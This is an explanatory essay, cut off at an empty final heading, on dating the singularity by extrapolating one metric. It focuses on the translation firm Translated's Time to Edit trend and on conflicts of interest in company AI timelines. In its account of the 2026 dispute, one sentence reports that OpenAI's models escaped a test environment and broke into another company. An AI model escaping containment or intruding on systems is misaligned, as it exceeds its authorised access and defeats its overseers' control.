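# Forecasting the Singularity from a Single Metric, and the Conflicts of Interest in Company Timelines

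## What does a forecast of the singularity from one metric claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and progress becomes too fast for anyone to predict or control. Some people forecast its date by choosing one quantity, such as the time translators need to correct a machine's work, plotting its past values, and extending the trend to a level that stands for human ability. The forecast is the date when the trend line reaches that level. Many of these forecasts come from companies that sell AI or supply the data behind the trend.

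### Good, Vinge and the runaway

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the series would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. But it follows only if each generation improves on the last by enough to keep the series going, which a reader may well doubt. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

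In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage and called the event the "singularity". He expected technology to produce entities with greater than human intelligence, which would then drive much faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities in still less time. He called this "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, but apparently for ordinary technical progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman intellect there would be only a glut of technical riches. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in a 2005 book and added a merger of people with computers. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity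 is already here* (2026).

### Four events under one word

People who announce dates for the singularity often treat four different events as one. Human parity means performing as well as human professionals on a stated task under a stated test. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that definitions of AGI vary and that there is no agreed threshold for AGI or for superintelligence, meaning intellect beyond the human level. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors. Runaway progress is the acceleration beyond prediction or control that Good and Vinge expected this to cause.

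None of these events guarantees another. Chess programs could already beat almost all human players in 1993, as Vinge noted that year, but that skill did not by itself bring AGI nearer. An AGI that matched people at every kind of desk work might still need months to get chips and run experiments before it could produce a successor. Even recursive self-improvement need not lead to runaway growth. If the first new generation gains 10 points of ability and each later one gains half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points, however many generations follow. Vinge also described a future in which engineers fail to automate design work, hardware performance levels off, and runaway growth never starts.

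The order of these events is not certain either. Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but the explosion he described depends only on its skill at designing machines. A system that excelled at AI research and was poor at much else could in principle set off the explosion before anyone had built an AGI. So a forecaster who gives a date for "the singularity" has to say which event the date is for and why the others should accompany it.

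### The five parts of the forecast

A single-metric forecast has five parts. The metric is the quantity measured, and the data series is its dated measurements. The fitted curve is the function that the forecaster draws through the series and extends into the future. The threshold is the value of the metric at which the forecast event is to occur. If *m*(*t*) is the fitted curve and *T* is the threshold, the forecast date is the time *t* at which *m*(*t*) = *T*. The linking assumption is the claim that reaching the threshold amounts to the larger event or soon leads to it. This assumption is not part of the equation, so it needs support beyond a correct calculation.

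Vinge's forecast had this form. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and based this "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His metric was hardware power, and his threshold was the power of a human brain. The link was his belief that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He allowed that the software would probably be tricky and might arrive well after the hardware.

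Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop already disagreed about the threshold. A minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another minority suspected that the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. Most accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. If hardware power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years and a factor of ten billion about 66, so the same metric and curve give 2012 or 2058.

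An invented example shows how each part can fail. A firm sells software that keeps accounts for small shops. At the start of each year, bookkeepers count the errors they correct per thousand of its entries: 16 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 10 in 2026. Human bookkeepers make 4 errors per thousand entries. A straight line through the counts reaches 4 at the start of 2029, so the firm announces that AGI will arrive that year.

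| Part | A possible error | What happens to the date |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Bookkeepers come to trust the software, check less carefully and catch fewer errors | The count falls without any improvement in the software, and the date loses its basis |
| Data series | The 2026 ledgers were easier; on the old ones the count would have been 11 | The refitted line reaches 4 at the end of 2029 |
| Fitted curve | Errors fall by a constant percentage each year, not a constant number | The curve reaches 4 in late 2031 |
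| Threshold | The right comparison is with the best bookkeepers, who make 1 error | The straight line reaches 1 in mid-2030 |
| Linking assumption | Software can keep accounts well and do little else | 2029 may be right for bookkeeping, but AGI has no date |

The errors also combine. A constant percentage decline with a threshold of 1 moves the date to 2040. Yet a percentage curve through the first and last counts misses the two between them by only about a third of a bookkeeping error, so nobody could confidently choose between the two shapes from the past data alone. More counts would help with that choice but not with the linking assumption, because they would still measure only bookkeeping.

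### The case for using one metric

Even if forecasting from a single metric is crude, it has considerable merit because it makes the forecast easier to test. Vinge mentioned a jibe by the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can move forward with the calendar indefinitely, so Vinge named fixed years. A published metric also lets readers check the forecast long before the final date, whereas Good's forecast offered no such test until the century ended. For the invented firm, the straight line implies 6 errors at the start of 2028, while the percentage curve implies about 7.3. Two more annual counts would help considerably in showing which shape is wrong.

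The method also takes little work, because an update needs only one new measurement. Its forecasts are harder to change arbitrarily without being noticed than an expert's intuitive ones. An expert can shift a date by five years because of a mood or a conversation, and outsiders will find no step in the reasoning to dispute. If a forecaster has published the series, the curve and the threshold, anyone can repeat the calculation and notice such a shift.

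However, this discipline begins only once the forecaster has committed to a metric. A forecaster with twenty data series can extend all of them and publish only the one that gives the date they like best. Every step of the published calculation may be correct, but the choice of series is biased, and readers can't see that because the other nineteen calculations were never published.

### Company timelines and conflicts of interest

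That possibility matters more when the forecaster has something to sell. A company timeline is a forecast of advanced AI that a firm or its leaders issue, or that rests on data only the firm holds. Someone making a claim has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose by what they say, whether or not that interest distorts the claim. The bookkeeping firm has a conflict of interest even if it reports every count honestly, because customers and investors may pay more for a product that seems to be on the way to AGI.

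A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The software's error rate, such as 10 errors per thousand entries, does not depend on who profits from the number. A firm may also be the only party with good data, so a reader who ignored every source with a conflict of interest would know less. The conflict does affect how much a reader should take on trust. An outsider can refit the curve if the data series is public, so the publisher's motives hardly matter to that part of the forecast. But if only the firm has the series, the reader has to rely on its honesty and on its judgement about what to measure and what to leave out.

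### The dispute of 2026

In 2026 several company leaders said the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in a podcast released on July 25, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, suggesting that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (quoted in againstmoloch, *AI Radar #27*).

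These speakers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". Altman had argued in 2025 for a "gentle singularity", a gradual change in which new abilities become routine. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, people could take each new ability as another sign that the change has arrived, which makes the claim very hard to test. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, was more explicit in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He used the word for AI that speeds up science until humans find it hard to keep up, and he cited AI's contributions to mathematics, drug design and laboratory work. He quoted Vinge, but his usage is closer to von Neumann's because it requires fast progress but not a machine that surpasses people at everything.

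In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives had defined the singularity. He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, a merger with computers and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and argued that the world met none of them. Clark's later lecture answers that complaint by defining the term, but the definition is weaker than any Marcus would accept.

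Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), judged Altman's use of the term by Vinge's meaning, which they read as requiring both recursive self-improvement and intelligence above the human level. They objected that a language model's internal parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the model cannot make itself smarter while it runs. This is true of the systems they describe, but Good's mechanism only needs machines that design better machines, and a model with fixed parameters can still help to design its successor. Their stronger objection is that people still start and direct each round of improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in systems that still cannot learn continually, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Jensen Huang dismissed the talk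 as "made up", although his company, Nvidia, sells chips for AI and might have been expected to welcome the excitement.

The argument revived in November, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture. Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and wrote "Welcome to the Singularity", without naming a model or giving further evidence, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. His reply is evidence against the arrival of AGI, which must cover the full range of human abilities. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, since a machine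 does not need to drive to do AI research. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a sign of extraordinary mathematical ability, but it does not show whether progress has escaped human control.

The payments company Stripe came closest to arguing from a measured trend. In an August letter, its founders told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". They cited business growth as evidence. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies more than doubled, and that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. Census data also show a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025. But Stripe didn't say what rate of company formation would mark a singularity, and useful software could produce the same surge without any machine exceeding human intelligence. Stripe also had an interest in the story,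 since 88% of the companies on the *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI firms use its products, according to the same letter, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*.

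## How did a translation company put a date on the singularity?

Translated, a translation firm in Rome, announced in *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI* (2022) that it had quantified AI's approach to the singularity "for the first time in history". It measured the time translators spent on corrections, which had been falling steadily, and expected it to reach the human level within several years. When Stripe's founders dated the singularity almost four years later, they didn't say what number would mark it.

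### Two billion corrections

Translated sells both human and machine translation. Its freelancers work in Matecat, a program that suggests a machine translation for each sentence and records how long they take to check and correct it. In 2011 the firm settled on a measure called Time to Edit (TTE), the average seconds per word that professional translators spend checking and correcting a machine translation. If a translator spends 50 seconds on a 20-word sentence, the TTE for that sentence is 2.5.

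Translated explained in *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* that its data came from more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, whom it describes as the highest performers. Average editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), and most later accounts repeat these figures. The threshold was 1 second per word, the time a top translator supposedly takes to check a top colleague's work. TNW reported that editing times would reach it "in around five years".

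Translated preferred time to the automatic scores that researchers normally use. Edit distance, for example, counts the characters a translator changes, so it would rate a sentence with one wrong letter as nearly perfect, even though that error can take a long time to notice and understand. Data from another firm, TranslateMedia, support this choice. In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) examined about 90 million words of the firm's work. She found only a moderate correlation (about −0.37) between the speed of post-editing, which is the correction of machine translations, and the amount of machine text that translators changed. A correlation of −1 would mean that more changes always went with slower work.

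Translated claimed more than its measurement could support. In a release of 20 December, Translated (2022) defined singularity in AI as the point at which AI will equal human intelligence. Its linking assumption was therefore that matching humans at translation meant matching them at every skill. To support this, the firm asserted that many AI researchers regard translation as the closest thing to AGI. Marco Trombetti, its chief executive, was more cautious. He told TNW that he expected the singularity within the decade "at least for the top 10 languages" and for text of average complexity. He said it had already happened in some specialised fields and a few languages, and might never happen for some rare languages. This can't be the singularity that Good and Vinge described, because it arrives separately for different languages and kinds of text.

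### What the average leaves out

Translated published its rules for choosing sentences, which is more than many forecasters do. They matter because each one changes the average.

| Rule | Translated's reason | Likely effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only completed jobs of high quality | To refine the sample | Removes careless work, which may have been fast |
| Keep only sentences with no match in a translation memory, a store of earlier translations | To refine the sample | Isolates the machine's contribution |
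| Keep only jobs into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | These languages have plentiful data and proven machine translation | Lowers it |
| Drop sentences that translators did not edit | They give no information about TTE | Raises it |
| Drop sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word | They suggest interruptions or unusual complexity | Lowers it |
| Drop adaptations between variants of one language, such as British to American English | They do not represent the problem | Probably raises it |
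| Drop large customers' jobs | Customised systems make their TTE far better than average | Raises it |

Leaving out large customers worked against the firm, since including them would have brought the average closer to the threshold. The choice of languages favours the firm, and the result gives no information about languages such as Finnish or Zulu.

The 10-second rule addresses a real problem, which is that recorded editing times can include breaks. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, timed professional translators and recorded a maximum of 1,482 seconds (almost 25 minutes) per word, presumably because someone had stopped working. They kept such sentences but capped the thinking time at 10 seconds per word, and they warned that the choice of filter significantly affects the result. Translated dropped the slow sentences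 altogether, which could distort the trend. Because of poor machine translations, many sentences in 2015 may really have taken 12 or 15 seconds per word. In that case, the rule removed more sentences from 2015 than from 2022 and made the improvement look smaller than it was.

The engine, the software that suggests translations, also changed during the series, and translators chose which one to use. In 2015 and 2016 the data came from Google's statistical engine, then from Google's neural one. ModernMT, Translated's own engine, which adapts to translators' corrections, arrived in 2018 and soon became the most popular. The firm expected TTE to drop suddenly with each major new model and was surprised that it declined smoothly. It suggested that translators had switched at different times, which spread out the gains. If that is right, the slope depends partly on how quickly people adopted new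 software. Once nearly everyone had moved to ModernMT, switching could no longer add to the gains, and further progress needed a better ModernMT or a successor.

Matecat also improved, which could have made translators faster even with identical suggestions. Translated judged this effect negligible because the time translators took to check perfect translations had stayed stable. That is good evidence that they were not reading faster, but a better program could still speed up typing or the search for a term. The firm also reported no significant change in the number of errors in the finished translations, so it is unlikely that translators saved time by letting more mistakes through.

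### From two averages to a date

TTE fell by 1.5 seconds from 2015 to 2022, or about 0.214 seconds a year. At that rate, it would fall the remaining one second in about 4.7 years. The line therefore reaches the threshold in late 2026 or in 2027, depending on which part of 2022 the last average represents.

Other curves pass through the same two points. If TTE falls by a constant percentage each year, that percentage is 7.7%. TTE then halves from 2 seconds to 1 in about 8.7 years, which moves the date to about 2031. The constant percentage might instead apply only to the time above 1 second, because nobody can check a sentence without reading it. That excess fell from 2.5 seconds to 1, or by 12.3% a year. At that rate it drops below a tenth of a second in about 2040 but never reaches zero, so TTE never reaches 1 second.

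| What falls steadily | TTE, *t* years after 2015 | Value in 2017 | Value in 2026 | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of seconds | 3.5 − 0.214*t* | 3.07 | 1.14 | About 2027 |
| The whole time, by a percentage | 3.5 × 0.923^*t* | 2.98 | 1.45 | About 2031 |
| The time above 1 second, by a percentage | 1 + 2.5 × 0.877^*t* | 2.92 | 1.59 | Never; within 0.1 second in about 2040 |

MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives one value between the two points, about 3 seconds in 2017. All three curves pass within a tenth of a second of it, and before 2022 they differ from each other by at most about 0.17 seconds. Translated had the whole series and called the plotted trend "surprisingly linear". With billions of edits, random error would be unlikely to hide a difference that small, but a new engine or a different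 mix of texts easily could.

MultiLingual put the crossing in 2027 or 2028. It also reported that TTE was falling by a little more than a tenth of a second a year, which is too slow for that forecast because the last second would take most of a decade. The published averages imply about twice that rate, so the yearly figure is probably a mistake.

The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because it would reach zero in 2031, when translators would need no time to check a sentence. If 1 second is the time needed to read a perfect sentence, TTE can't fall below that threshold either. TTE could fall at a constant rate until it reached 1 second and then stop, but slowing gradually as it nears 1 second seems at least as natural, and that gives the latest of the three dates.

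### The missing perfect sentences

A more serious problem is that Translated dropped every sentence that translators left unchanged. The firm calls a machine translation perfect when it takes no longer to check than a flawless human one, so this rule removed the machine's successes from the measurement. The following analysis uses invented numbers because the firm's account does not give the share of sentences that needed no edit.

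In a hypothetical batch of 100 sentences of equal length, 40 need no correction and take translators 1 second per word to read. The other 60 need corrections and take 2.5 seconds per word. The mean over all the sentences is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.9 seconds per word, but the reported average is 2.5 because it counts only the edited sentences. If the engine improves so that 70 sentences need no correction and the other 30 still take 2.5 seconds per word, the true mean falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.45 seconds per word, while the reported average stays at 2.5.

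The reported TTE could even rise. Suppose 30 of the 60 edited sentences took 1.5 seconds per word and the other 30 took 3.5, which again averages 2.5. A better engine will probably fix the easy sentences first. Only the 30 hard ones would then remain in the sample, and the reported TTE would rise to 3.5 seconds, although the true mean would have fallen from 1.9 to 1.75.

None of this shows that Translated exaggerated. The rule can conceal progress, so machine translation may have improved more than the published averages suggest. But the rule does undermine the date, because the forecast compares this average with a threshold of a different kind.

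### Where does the 1 second come from?

Translated set its threshold at 1 second per word, based on how long translators take to check a colleague's translation that needs no editing. MultiLingual explains that this allows for reading and processing the text. The data series, however, contains only sentences that needed editing, which takes time on top of the reading. Its average can therefore approach 1 second per word only if the editing takes almost no time.

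Taken literally, the method might never detect a perfect machine. If an engine translated 999 of 1,000 sentences flawlessly, the reported TTE would be the time translators spent on the thousandth. A fair test would either count every sentence for both people and machines or drop the unedited ones for both.

In a second release, dated 21 December, Translated (2022) described a threshold closer to that test. Machines would reach it when translators spent as long correcting a machine's translation as a peer's. But peers make mistakes. By the firm's own figures, machine-translated text still contained about 10 errors per thousand words after one review by a top translator. Correcting ordinary human work should therefore take longer than 1 second per word.

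Terribile's data give an idea of how much longer. In the middle half of jobs at TranslateMedia, revisers checked human translations at 1,200 to 3,870 words an hour, or 3 to 0.9 seconds per word. Translated's baseline is near the fast end of that range. On the straight line, machines draw level in 2024 if the threshold is 1.5 seconds, in 2022 if it is 2, and in 2017 if it is 3. The comparison is rough, because most of TranslateMedia's texts were marketing copy and its clock stopped during long pauses. Post-editing there typically took 2.5 to 6.8 seconds per word, so that firm's data don't show that machines had already caught up. Still, the baseline is uncertain by a second or two, which moves the date about as far as the choice of curve does.

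Averages of this kind can also mislead. When Terribile compared post-editing from English into Polish with translation from scratch, post-editing looked 18% faster on average but was slower in 89% of jobs. The average was skewed by the remaining jobs, which were extremely fast and included at least one that must have been a recording error.

Zouhar and colleagues ran a nearly direct test of Translated's criterion. They gave 15 professionals Czech translations of English texts to correct. The translations came from 13 machine translation systems and, unlabelled, from a human. The professionals took 3.17 seconds per word to correct the human translation and between 4.10 and 8.25 to correct the machine ones, so the human translation was clearly ahead. In the second stage, other professionals reviewed the corrected texts along with some uncorrected ones. They spent 5.31 seconds per word on the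 uncorrected human translation but only 3.96 on the uncorrected output of one machine system, which by Translated's criterion had therefore reached the singularity by 2021. Yet in the first stage, that system's output had been among the slowest to correct, at 8.01 seconds per word.

The experiment covered only 99 passages, so neither ranking deserves much confidence. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may not have expected raw translations. Editing time evidently depends on the editor and what they think they were given, as well as on the quality of the text. Averaging over billions of edits, as Translated does, evens out differences between individuals but doesn't remove a change in what translators as a group expect from machines, such as the growing trust in the bookkeeping example.

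### Can progress stay linear?

Logrus Global, a competitor, objected early to the straight line in Trombetti's chart. He had shown the chart at SlatorCon, a translation industry conference, where he gave a keynote in June 2022, according to Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023*. In *The path to signularity is not linear* (the spelling is original), Logrus Global argued that halving an AI system's error rate becomes exponentially more expensive as the system improves, so progress must slow down and the singularity might never arrive. It also said that many different curves would fit Trombetti's data, and drew a flattening one over his line.

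The company's evidence came from its own experiments. It had adapted two translation models to its material, a small one with 7.6 million parameters and a large one from Meta with 4.7 billion. It then scored them with hLEPOR, which rates a translation by its similarity to a reference version. The small model scored 0.49 and the large one 0.60, a modest gain for about 600 times as many parameters. Adapting the small model had raised its score by about the same amount, from 0.37 to 0.49.

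Translated agreed, hypothesizing that each unit of progress takes exponentially more resources than the one before and that the industry supplies them. It cited computing power that doubles every two years, algorithms that became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2019, and 6.2% annual growth in the number of words translated. If TTE falls by a fixed amount each time resources double, and resources double at regular intervals, then TTE falls in a straight line over time.

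Translated assumes that each doubling of resources cuts a fixed number of seconds. Logrus Global's remark about halving suggests that each doubling instead removes a fixed fraction of the remaining errors. If so, the same growth in resources shrinks the gap by a constant percentage a year, as in the third curve in the table above, which comes close to zero in about 2040 but never reaches it. Whether the gap closes in 2027 or never closes therefore depends on a small difference in an assumption that neither firm tested.

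Logrus Global's experiment can't settle the question because its two models give only two points, and a gain of 0.11 for a 600-fold increase in size is just as compatible with a fixed gain per doubling. The critic also said that the data fit many curves, then too confidently declared that the right one was certainly not a straight line. But its warning about resources also applies to Translated's account. The supply of translated text grows 6.2% a year, so it takes more than eleven years to double, far longer than computing power does. If text became the bottleneck, the line would bend even while chips kept improving.

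### A singularity with three names

In November 2024 the firm brought the date forward. Translated's *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) presented a new model, Lara, and said the company expected to reach "language singularity" in 2025. The new term dropped the reference to human intelligence in general, but the threshold was still the point when top translators spend as much time reviewing an AI's translation as a colleague's. Sold reported in *Translator aims for singularity* that Trombetti promised to reach one second per word the following year. In February Translated (2025) repeated the forecast, now for the end of 2025, and called the event the "linguistic singularity".

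The firm still defined the singularity by time, but its evidence measured errors. Trombetti told Sold that the error rate had fallen in a year from 11 per thousand words to 2.5, against 4.6 for the average translator and one for a perfect translator. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* also charts "progress toward language singularity" in errors per thousand words. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a machine had produced each text, which is a sound precaution, but the texts were chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. On business texts from tourism, finance and technology, at least two of three professionals accepted only 65% of Lara's sentences as fit for professional use, compared with 54% to 58% for Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o. A model can therefore make fewer errors than the average translator on one kind of text while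 professionals reject a third of its sentences on another.

Translated also planned to increase its computing from the 1.2 million GPU hours used to train Lara to 20 million in 2025, according to the company's *The Power of Languages*. That is about 17 times as much, or roughly eight years of growth at the pace the firm had assumed in 2022. By the firm's own theory, this increase could well justify an earlier date.

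But 2025 ended without an announcement that the event had happened. In *Toward Universal Understanding* (November 2025), Translated reported that a new version of Lara was "approaching single-pass human translation quality", meaning the quality of a human translation that nobody has reviewed. The claim applied only to user-generated text in the most widely spoken languages, and the paper gave no editing time.

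Other, undated pages on the firm's website define the singularity even less precisely. *The Future of AI Translation* defines "translation singularity" as the moment when AI consistently matches top human translators, and names TTE as the measure without giving a value. *Time to Edit (TTE)* puts the singularity where TTE "approaches zero". TTE cannot approach zero if reading a perfect sentence takes 1 second per word, and using zero as the target would move the straight-line date from about 2027 to 2031. *AI Singularity in Translation* calls the timeline "a subject of debate" and predicts substantial reductions in TTE within the next decade.

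Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), the firm's main announcement that summer, was released on July 30 and no longer mentions TTE or the singularity. It compares translations by blind human evaluation, speed and cost. Translated's *The world's most reliable AI translator* reports that at least two of three professionals rated 82% of Lara's translations accurate, against 80% each for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The test covered 16,800 translations from English into 21 languages. These figures give the share of sentences that professionals accept, which Translated's TTE average had excluded. They can't extend the old TTE series, because nobody can convert a percentage of accepted sentences into seconds per word.

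The launch of Lara 3 also gave some support to Logrus Global's argument. Translated said that all earlier machine translation had learned by imitating human examples, and that this approach has "an inherent ceiling". Lara 3 adds a stage in which the model tries several translations and learns from an automatic judge. If imitation had a ceiling, the improvement of 2015 to 2022 could not have continued to perfection without a new method. Inventing new methods does keep a trend going, as Translated might reply, but the timing of an invention is much harder to extrapolate than an average.

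Translated appears to have published no TTE average since the 2 seconds of 2022. A new average, measured under the old rules, would test the forecast. A value near 1.1 seconds for 2026 would favour the straight line, and one near 1.5 or 1.6 would favour the slower curves. The firm still promotes TTE to its customers, so it presumably has the number. It may have stopped publishing it because the trend slowed, because language models changed how translators work, or because other figures made better advertising.

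### The same 2 seconds, four years on

Journalists have kept repeating the forecast using the 2022 figures. In January 2023, Protothema's *Humanity may reach Singularity within just 7 years, trend shows* carried a story that Futurism credited to *Popular Mechanics*. The seven years probably came from the firm's looser prediction of a date before 2030, since its straight-line projection gave only about five. Futurism was sceptical and noted that a translation company had chosen to measure the singularity within its own part of the industry. Others exaggerated the claim. PC Gamer's headline was *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*, although Translated had written that machines "won't ever replace humans".

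Later retellings shortened the predicted wait. A post on Chess.com retold the story under the title *Humanity may reach singularity within just 6 years*. In August 2025, the blog survival8 (2025) wrote that editors "now" needed about 2 seconds per word and that AI could match human translators by the end of the decade. In March 2026, OKDiario ran the headline *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026). The article gave "closer to 2 seconds" as the figure for "today", but cautioned that near-human translation is not AGI.

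Each new headline kept the end date near 2030 and reduced the number of years left, as if the trend were on schedule, but none of these articles included a new measurement. If translators had still needed 2 seconds per word in March 2026, progress would have been well behind the forecast, because the straight line required about 1.1 seconds by then. A new line from 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2026 would not reach the threshold until 2033.

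## Does matching humans at one skill show general intelligence?

Translated claims that AI will equal human intelligence once translators spend no longer editing a machine's translation than a colleague's. This holds only if translating that well requires a general understanding of the world. That premise is much older than the company, and there is a serious argument for it.

### Why translation seemed to need a whole mind

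In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His example, in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, was a short story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." The pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, and many languages have different words for the two. Grammar doesn't show which pen is meant, so the translator has to know roughly how big these objects are. Bar-Hillel thought a program could manage this only with a universal encyclopaedia, which he dismissed as fantasy.

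A text can be about any subject, and translating it correctly may depend on a fact about that subject or an inference from several facts. So a machine that translated every text perfectly would need to know about every subject and be able to reason about it, which is close to a definition of general intelligence. The company Translated relied on a short version of this argument when it said that language requires an accurate model of reality, more so than any other "narrow AI".

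Researchers came to call such problems "AI-complete", a term usually credited to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s and modeled on "NP-complete" from computer science. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for thousands of others, because mathematicians have shown how to convert one into another. Nobody has shown how to convert other intellectual tasks into translation. In the conversation test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge can at least ask the machine to attempt any task that fits into words, whereas a translator only carries over what an author has already worked out. Translating a paper on chip design may require following the reasoning, but it doesn't require the ability to design the chip. This matters for the singularity because Good's mechanism needs machines that invent things.

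### Chess, pronouns and averages

People have made the same argument about other skills. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer talking about poetry to playing chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

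Chess alone doesn't refute the translation argument, because chess has 64 squares and fixed rules, while language is open-ended. A closer comparison is the Winograd schema, a kind of puzzle that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to decide what "it" means. A translator into German has to make the same choice, because the words for trophy and suitcase have different genders and take different pronouns. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2023) recounts that by 2019 language models trained on puzzles of this type were solving more than 90% of them. Those models were still poor at many things that people find easy.

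Bar-Hillel was partly right. Machines needed something like his encyclopaedia, and they acquired much of it by learning from enormous amounts of text. But they had enough of it to interpret the pronouns long before they had enough for all other tasks.

The argument also concerns perfect translation of every text, whereas forecasts such as Translated's use parity on average, a much weaker condition. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 sentences require real insight into the subject. A human translator makes mistakes in 25 sentences, mostly through tiredness and haste. A machine fails on all 20 difficult sentences and 5 others. Their error rates are the same, so the machine has reached parity by that measure without showing any insight. Only the score on the 20 difficult sentences would test the linking assumption, and that score has little effect on an average over ordinary work.

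### Microsoft's parity claim of 2018

Microsoft announced that machines were catching up with translators before the company Translated did. In March 2018, a large Microsoft team, Hassan and colleagues, published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They used a public test set of 2,001 sentences from WMT, a yearly conference whose organisers test translation systems on unseen texts. Bilingual crowd workers compared each Chinese sentence with an English version and rated the translation from 0 to 100, without seeing the rest of the article. Microsoft's best system and a professional translation that the company had commissioned both averaged about 69. The team had defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference, so the system met that definition. The claim covered only news translated from Chinese into English.

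Two groups re-tested the claim within months, using Microsoft's output. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) replaced the crowd workers with professional translators and used only articles originally written in Chinese. The translators chose the better of the machine and human versions, shown side by side, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole documents. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese text, while others judged only how well the English read.

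| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The professionals had no significant preference either when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, the task nearest to Microsoft's, but they preferred the human translation when they saw whole documents. The machine had translated each sentence separately, so it could give one service several names in the same article. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that. The human translation was also in better English, even sentence by sentence, but Microsoft's raters had not judged fluency separately.

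Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found another cause in *Attaining the Unattainable?* About half of the Chinese sentences in the test set had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text and to keep traces of the first language's structure, so it is easier to translate back into English. The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on text originally written in English. Professional translators also agreed with one another more often than other raters did, and they distinguished human from machine translation more clearly.

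Microsoft's system did match the human translation in the test that the team described. The result changed because the test did, so the re-tests don't show that Microsoft misreported its results. The definition of parity was also generous. If parity means finding no significant difference, a small or careless study is more likely to find it than a large, careful one, because noise hides real differences. The machine still won more than a third of the comparisons in the document test, so it was clearly a strong system, but the re-tests removed the reason for saying it had caught up with human translation.

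### Machines against translators since then

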